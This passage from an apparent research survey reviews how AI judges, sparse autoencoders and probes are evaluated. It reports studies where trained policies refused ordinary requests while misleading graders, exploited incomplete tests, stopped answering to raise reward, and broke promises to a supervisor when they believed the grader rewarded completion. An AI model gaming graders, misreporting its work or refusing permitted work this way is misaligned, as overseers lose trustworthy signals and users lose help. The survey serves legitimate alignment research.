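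That conclusion is shakier than the measurements, because it assumes that the gain from each extra judge keeps shrinking by a constant factor. In theory, if every judge has a correlation r with people and a correlation ρ with every other judge, the average of k judges has a correlation with people of

r × √(k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

This formula matches the five-judge results to within about 0.02. As k grows, it approaches a ceiling of r/√ρ, which is lower the more the judges have in common. The ceiling is 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.49 for hallucinations. By this formula, a panel of about eight judges would match one person on hallucinations, but no panel would quite match one person on linguistic acceptability.

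The gap varied a lot between languages, from large in Bengali to almost absent in Telugu. The good result on verifiable questions also comes from a single rubric.

On a second dataset, about community health, judges choosing between two answers agreed with each other far more than with people (kappa of 0.445 against 0.128). Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three judges on human ratings of similar answers. The judges then used a much wider range of scores, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. One judge reached 0.18 when it also saw examples of human ratings while grading. There is no figure for how much people agreed with each other on this dataset, so it is unclear how well a judge could have done.

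Some developers screen judges by their similarity to other judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened judges this way for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two judges small enough to run locally were statistically indistinguishable from commercial ones on six of seven measures. DeShong and colleagues use the procedure only to narrow down the candidates. They say that experts still have to grade the coach's answers before anyone can know whether the judges are right, and no expert had done so yet.

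### Judging safety research

AI companies hope to automate parts of safety research, which would require models that can tell good research proposals from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability by asking models which of two proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer.

Reliable labels were hard to get, even from people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

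The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how well each proposal fitted it.

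With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does show that models that lead on other tasks don't necessarily share researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't establish whether those preferences are correct. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

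Models do better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) pairs experiments from published machine learning papers with versions that have one flaw in the method. A model had to pick the sound version in both orders of presentation. Opus 5 did this for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, although it had been near chance on *TASTE*. A human check suggests that about 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the failures may come from faulty pairs. Models often changed their verdicts when the order changed, and they tended to favor flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

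### Training against a judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement predicts what happens in training. Liu and colleagues trained policies with a range of judges and had a stronger judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. They first had gpt-oss-120b grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and used these grades to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some judges gave a grade immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first.

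Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it treats a grade that is one point off as a smaller error than one that is five points off. They then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

Most of the reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b (distillation), then trained with reinforcement learning to predict its grades. Two others were trained without distillation.

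| Judge used in training | Agreement before policy training | Training judge's grades at the end | Grades from gpt-oss-120b at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | High | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | High | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.851 | High | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.860 | High | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.859 | High | High |
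| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.893 | High | High |

Policies trained with each kind of judge got high grades from that judge, often at or near the maximum of 9. When the judge didn't reason, the policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, as in the overoptimization curves from Gao and colleagues. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

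Judges' agreement before training didn't predict which policies would keep their high grades from gpt-oss-120b. The 4B judge with distillation had almost the same agreement as the 8B judge without it, and lower agreement than both 14B judges. But only the 4B judge's policies ended with high grades.

Those high grades were also undeserved. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B distilled judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the grader about what the rules allowed and how good the answer was. It improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests it had found a strategy that worked. When they rewrote the grading instructions to warn against this strategy, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

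A different judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to detect this. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

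So a policy can raise its grades from the training judge, a stronger judge and an unrelated benchmark at the same time without getting better. Distillation may have made this easier, because a small judge that imitates the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b may also learn its blind spots, so that whatever fools the small judge fools the large one as well. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found the problem by reading the outputs themselves, and collected no other human ratings.

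Agreement predicted the results of training better when the judges differed only in how much they reasoned. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to imitate short, medium and long reasoning, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose with length, from 0.80 to 0.86 to 0.89, and its final grades for the policies generally improved in the same order. But if policies can raise those grades by misleading gpt-oss-120b, predicting the grades correctly may be of little use.

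### A model that stopped answering

A simpler experiment shows how a policy can earn more reward by avoiding the question. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward came from a formula rather than a judge. The formula counted words, case citations and legal jargon, as a crude stand-in for a grader that prefers professional-sounding answers. Correctness had no effect on the reward.

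They tested the model on 320 separate questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers, since 65.7% of 10.9% is 7.2%. The apparent improvement on answered questions involves only about 35 answers and could be due to chance. In a smaller test, the model answered only five questions after training and got one right.

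The model may have learned to write longer outputs rather than to avoid commitment. Sahoo and Shenk limited each output to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the model filled the available space, and many outputs probably stopped before reaching the answer. A test with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations, but they haven't run one.

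The study also tracked a "true reward" during training, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. It stayed close to zero throughout, even as the model stopped answering. Calculated from the table, it would be 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards, because a model that guesses and a model that says nothing both average zero. An independent score can therefore also miss the failure, unless it counts unanswered questions separately.

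### Learning what the grader wants

The failures so far came from errors in the grader. A policy could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whether or not its developers want that behavior. As long as the grader is right, this policy behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intend, so no test of the grader's accuracy could distinguish the two policies.

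Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They used versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of made-up news articles, memos and similar documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

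The documents needed to describe what both the grader and the developers wanted. If they had described only the grader's wishes, a well-meaning model might have assumed that its developers shared them. Højmark and colleagues kept these wishes out of the prompt because the model might otherwise have recognized the situation as a test.

In the main experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The first two columns of results show how often it broke the promise. The last shows the difference in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p.

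| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

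Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. But only two of the four main coding tests showed a clear increase, and the evidence from the other two was mixed.

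To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the leadership or users, and tested whether the method could identify whom each version was trained to please. It worked in most cases, with the exception of the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader in three of the four tests, perhaps because it had learned its role less well than the others.

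These results come from a single training run, and the released o3 also had safety training, so it may behave differently. The grader in the documents was a program that checks code, and the study didn't test whether models learn to follow a language model judge in the same way. The study still gives a reason to distrust good grades from any grader that a policy can recognize, because a policy that keeps promises when it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop keeping them when it believes nobody is grading.

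### Checkable answers and specific rubrics

Judges work better when they have something definite to check. Han and colleagues gave 54 judges a reference answer to compare against, and 27 of them agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or slightly better. Some of these 27 were fairly small open models. The 88% that Mukherjee and colleagues found for task quality is consistent with this.

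Besides this evidence on grading, there is some from training. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning judges worked well as rewards for safety training and did better than rule-based checks on general reasoning problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, more discriminating rubrics also led to better policies, although a language model judged the results.

However, rubrics are not a reliable fix. When Liu and colleagues gave a 14B judge rubrics written for each request, its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.42 to 0.61 without fine-tuning and from 0.88 to 0.90 with fine-tuning. The policies trained with the fine-tuned judge still learned to exploit it.

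Policies can also exploit a program that checks their answers if the checks are incomplete. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with deliberate loopholes. The share of these tests that the model's programs passed rose to 0.86, while the share of the complete tests they passed peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12. By the end, around 65% of the programs passed the incomplete tests but failed the actual task.

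Beigi and colleagues found early signs of cheating by questioning the model being trained. At each stage of training, they showed it finished solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what the tests failed to check. The model became better at answering these questions before it began to cheat regularly. When it answered well but still rarely cheated, a sharp rise in cheating tended to follow.

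## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction and usefulness

Training a policy against a reward model or a judge exposes the grader's errors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is rarely under this pressure, because researchers train it on the activations of a finished language model, which doesn't adapt to it. The pressure comes instead from the researchers, who have designed a series of SAEs that copy activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and who usually present this as progress. But they want an SAE that helps people detect, explain or change what a model is doing.

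### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE handles one activation at a time, usually from a single token at a chosen layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version with these steps:

1. Subtract a learned offset b from the activation z.
2. Multiply the result by a matrix of encoder weights, which gives one number for each latent.
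3. Set most of these numbers to zero. The remaining ones are the latent strengths, h.
4. Multiply each dictionary item by its latent's strength, add up the results and add b back. This gives the copy, ẑ.

Designs differ mainly in how they set latents to zero. Take the activation (3, 4), with b = 0 and dictionary items (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder weights equal the dictionary items, the three latents are 3, 4 and 5.

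- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers. With k = 1 it keeps only the 5, and the copy is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact.
- A ReLU SAE, the original design, sets only negative numbers to zero, so it must first subtract something to silence the other two latents. Subtracting 4.5 from each leaves strengths of 0, 0 and 0.5. The copy is (0.3, 0.4), which points in the right direction but is far too small.
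- A JumpReLU SAE sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 4.5, the copy is exact again.

A ReLU SAE can learn larger weights to make up for some of this, but the penalty on latent activations in its loss still pulls the reconstruction toward zero. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because k already limits the number of active latents, so its main loss is just the squared error.

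Researchers describe the result with two numbers, *L0* and explained variance. *L0* is the average number of active latents per token, usually between 20 and 200. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations.

Neither number shows how much of the dictionary is in use. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could stop activating during training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports that TopK SAEs lost over 95% of their latents at typical sparsity levels in a synthetic test with strongly overlapping dictionary items.

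### Loss recovered

Researchers also check how well the language model works with the SAE inserted. They replace the activation with the SAE's copy, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure its loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token). They compare this with the loss when they replace the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

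Here is an invented example:

| What the later layers receive | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| SAE's copy | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| Zeros | 12.0 | 0.0006% |

The SAE recovers (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 97%, of the loss. Even so, the remaining rise of 0.3 lowers the typical probability of the right token by a quarter, which is a large drop in capability for a language model.

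The percentage is high because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. A model guessing uniformly at random among about 163,000 tokens would also have a loss of 12.0. If the loss with zeros were 5.0, the same SAE would recover only 90%, even though the language model would perform just as well with the SAE's reconstructions.

Gao and colleagues found the same thing with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and recovered 98.2% of the loss. They estimated that with this SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. They prefer this comparison to loss recovered because it doesn't depend on an artificially bad baseline.

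An SAE's squared reconstruction error predicts the model's loss with the SAE inserted. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied the size of the SAE, the error and the loss were related by a clean power law.

### Perfect copies that explain nothing

An SAE can have a perfect reconstruction score and no explanatory value. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. The dictionary has a latent for every possible activation, so the SAE only has to look up the matching one. Reconstruction is exact, and L0 is 1, the lowest useful value. But each latent only identifies a particular activation, so it doesn't show which concepts are present.

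Real SAEs are much narrower than this, but the same incentive distorts them more mildly. *SAEBench* describes *feature absorption*, which can happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents a pig by adding a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both latents to be active on text about pigs. It could instead learn one latent for the sum of the two directions and leave the "mammal" latent inactive on pigs. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, with only one active latent.

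If a quarter of all texts about mammals are about pigs, this change lowers the average number of active latents on those texts from 1.25 to 1. The SAE's score improves, but anyone who uses the "mammal" latent to find texts about mammals now misses a quarter of them and couldn't tell from the latent's other activations. SAEBench describes a similar latent for words starting with S, which inexplicably fails to activate on 5% of them.

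### Better copies and other tasks

To see whether better reconstruction comes with other benefits, the SAEBench team trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models. Dictionaries had between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The benchmark has eight scores:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the language model run on the SAE's copies? |
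| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it? |
| Sparse probing | How well do the k most relevant latents classify texts by a known concept? |
| Feature absorption | How often do other latents take over part of a concept? |
| RAVEL | Can changing latents move Paris to Japan while its language stays French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove knowledge of biology but leave other knowledge intact? |
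| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does deleting a few latents stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the latents for one class damage only that class's probe? |

A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest dictionary therefore needs latents for general concepts, which probably makes absorption less common. Requiring each dictionary to work by itself also makes the SAE's reconstructions slightly worse. At low L0, the Matryoshka design ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, but at L0 between 40 and 200 it was the best on five of the eight scores.

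Increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. But for most designs, it worsened absorption and made it harder to remove a spurious correlation.

Loss recovered was more useful for spotting a bad design than for picking the best one, much like ranking accuracy for reward models. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered and did worse than other designs on five of the eight scores. But wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying texts with a single latent.

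### SAE probes and plain probes

The SAEBench scores mostly compare SAEs with each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs do a practical job better than simpler tools. They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The probes used activations from the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

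Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the encoder's output for an activation, restricted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The alternatives, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activation.

Their comparison resembles a practitioner's decision. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test AUROC.

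With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, and thought SAEs would help more when data were poor, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5, and data with up to half the labels flipped. Adding SAE probes didn't improve average performance in any of these settings.

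SAE probes also often generalized worse to changed inputs. One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, although its label wasn't limited to English.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each latent's highest activation over the whole text. SAE probes then beat single-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But only the SAE probes had access to the whole text. When the researchers added a plain probe that also used every token, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

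The usual reconstruction score predicted these results poorly. At a given width, SAEs with higher L0 made better probes, although SAE designers treat lower L0 as an improvement. Probe performance rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the increase was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

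These experiments can't show that SAEs fail to find the model's concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect dictionary might give only a mild advantage in probing, because ordinary probes are already good.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written labels for SAE latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

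The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
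| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, beat SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

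The labels caused much of the SAE's poor detection result. When Wu and colleagues picked a latent using the training examples instead of its label, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed 90% of the gap to difference in means, though a classifier that only counts words did almost as well. Wu and colleagues say the published labels are often shallow, describing particular words rather than abstract ideas.

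Better detection didn't improve steering. The latents chosen with examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and the linear probe steered worse still, though it was one of the best detectors. A direction that helps detect a concept isn't necessarily one the model uses to produce it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They relabeled SAE latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They looked for latents that were active throughout posts with a certain tag and rarely active elsewhere, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, scores on several sites were about as high as AxBench's result for LoRA, but prompting was still better.

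This comparison favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the SAE and kept only concepts for which it had a good latent, whereas AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested every method on all of them. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, which may be harder, and prompting also did better with the new labels. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a developer who needs to steer a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

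It also gives some support to a different component metric, since latents that matched a tag well steered better than random ones, even under their old Neuronpedia labels and without a filter for their effect on the model's output. An earlier study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), compared automated interpretability scores with steering. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, it found some correlation, mostly for JumpReLU SAEs with low L0. In their own tests, low L0 made little difference.

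### The search for harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and released Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Kantamneni, Wu and their colleagues tested. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from this team reported negative results. They had tried to detect users with harmful intent, including those who disguise their requests with jailbreaks (text meant to bypass a model's safety training).

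The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a task such as listing synonyms for its key words. The team expected SAE probes to do well on the test prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

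An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Around 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations to test directly whether they keep the information this task needs. This probe scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for the new jailbreaks, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

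Explained variance detects this kind of loss poorly because it weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. If a property shifts activations along a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance, an SAE can drop that direction completely and still explain 99.9%. An SAE can also miss rare concepts with little effect on its score, because they contribute little to an error averaged over ordinary text.

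Smith and colleagues caution that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even an ideal SAE would have no latent for it. The SAE might also lack the relevant concepts or mix them with others. They gave SAE research lower priority, partly because other teams had reported similar failures, but they didn't call SAEs useless. They recommend that future work focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

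### Dictionaries with random parts

A score meant to show what an SAE has learned should fall sharply if part of the SAE is never trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by freezing either the dictionary or the encoder at random values and training the other. Either change worsened the language model's loss only modestly when the researchers inserted the SAE. When they let the random dictionary items move slightly during training, the SAE closely matched a fully trained ReLU SAE and sometimes beat it.

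On sparse probing with five latents, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained SAEs. Good scores on these metrics are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary items correspond to the model's concepts. However, the frozen SAEs are only partly random. When the dictionary is frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, which may be enough for probing.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

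If reconstruction is a poor guide, researchers need other scores, and those can be wrong too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, from May 2026, checks six such scores. Its author, David Chanin, had also worked on SAEBench.

The true list of concepts in a language model is unknown, so Chanin used artificial activations with a known list of 16,384 features, each a random direction. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "pig" can be active only if "mammal" is. Some features are active often, but most are rarely active. A program makes each activation by picking a set of active features, giving each a random strength and adding them up.

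Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations. Each had 4,096 latents, so none could learn every feature. One measure of an SAE's true quality pairs its latents with the true features and averages the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. Chanin then rebuilt the SAEBench tasks with artificial features in place of real concepts. In sparse probing, for instance, a task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows Spearman correlations between each score and how closely the SAEs matched the true features.

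| Score | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for mixed combinations of features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The mixed combinations pair features that are common enough for the SAE to learn with ones that are probably too rare.

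Sparse probing scores reflect an SAE's match with the true features reasonably well until they saturate. When probes used 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, so the score couldn't distinguish between SAEs whose match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents are unrelated to how well an SAE matches the true features. They have a correlation of −0.69 with a second measure of quality, whether latents are active at the right times. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs still scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features. With more latents, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

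The same two scores, SCR and TPP, failed on a real language model. With 500 latents, both fell as training went on, which would imply that an SAE is best before training. TPP also varied a lot when the researcher scored the same SAE with five different random seeds. With 50 latents, TPP averaged 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

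This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because two of the five scores on which they led were SCR and TPP. The other three, sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, still support the claim that the SAE with the best reconstruction isn't the best for other purposes.

The most reliable score was a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the result by only about 0.2%. But even this version was poor at distinguishing SAEs of the same design with slightly different settings. On four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measurements showed a clear difference, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. For several of the other measurements, the best variant changed with the random seed used in training.

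Squared error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any other score, which may help explain why researchers keep using it. A designer can immediately see how a small change affects squared error, while a more relevant score might show only noise.

Tests on artificial features can show that a score is bad more easily than they can show that it is good. These features are constructed as directions that add together, and real models may not represent every concept that way. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features because both require real text or a real language model. Even a score that perfectly tracks how well an SAE recovers known features might not predict whether the SAE is useful.

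Automated interpretability can also give a high score to a description that is far too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent from earlier work that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can score well because it covers every case in which the latent is active, even though it also covers uses of "stop" that don't activate the latent.

Averaging scores over latents can also make a bad SAE look good. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad SAE in which most latents each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. Suppose 9,900 latents score 0.95 but are each active on one token in 100,000, and 100 latents score 0.10 and are each active on one token in ten. The plain average is 0.94. Weighted by how often each latent is active, the average is 0.11, which better reflects what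 a person would see when inspecting the latents active on a typical sentence. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In most of these tests, the researchers already had a concept in mind and often had labelled examples of it, so they could train a probe or write a prompt instead of using an SAE. The best defense of SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, and both teams with negative results on probing had some success using SAEs this way.

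Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, so a probe trained on that data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They fixed this and similar flaws before running the main comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAE in that comparison, but the SAE had helped to clean the data.

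Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human-written and AI-written text. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a period.

They also found errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact mislabelled. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent sided with the majority much more often than a logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels did. The latent's AUROC against the original labels was only 0.76, but this score penalizes correct answers wherever the labels are wrong. If a quarter of the labels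 are wrong, a detector that is always right agrees with only 75% of them.

Simpler methods could find the same problems. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A logistic regression also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences. But they made these checks after the SAE had shown them what to look for. A single probe also gives only one direction, which may mix several patterns that an SAE can list separately.

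Smith and colleagues mention two other promising uses: auditing models and generating hypotheses about labelled text. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering experiments may help with such exploration. If strengthening a latent makes the model write about baseball, that is better evidence that "baseball" is the right label than a list of matching texts.

Among existing scores, sparse probing with one latent across many tasks is probably the best guide for this use. People exploring a dataset usually examine latents one at a time, so it helps if each concept has its own latent. The score is also very repeatable, and in Chanin's tests its correlation with the known answer ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the task. However, it can only test concepts that somebody has already labelled, so we have to treat those as a sample of the unknown ones.

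A good latent is also of little help if its label is misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a researcher browsing labels would pass over it. In AxBench, latents chosen by label had an AUROC of 0.695, which suggests that such mismatches are common. A score for discovery should therefore test the label along with the latent.

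A direct test would be to hide known flaws in datasets or models and give researchers a fixed amount of time to find them, some with an SAE and some with only simpler tools. Repeating this with several SAEs would show whether an SAE's performance on one-latent probing predicts how many flaws people find with it. The successes so far are individual cases from a few datasets, and neither team counted how often the SAE failed to help.

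## Probes: reading a property and controlling behavior

Researchers train a probe to read one property chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. They can use the probe as a monitor, which only requires correct readings, or for steering, where they add its weights to the model's activations as a direction to try to change its behavior. Classification accuracy tests a monitor almost directly, at least on familiar inputs, but it tests a steering direction much less directly.

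### How probes learn

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. For an activation z, the probe estimates

P(property present) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·z + b))]

where w·z is the weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

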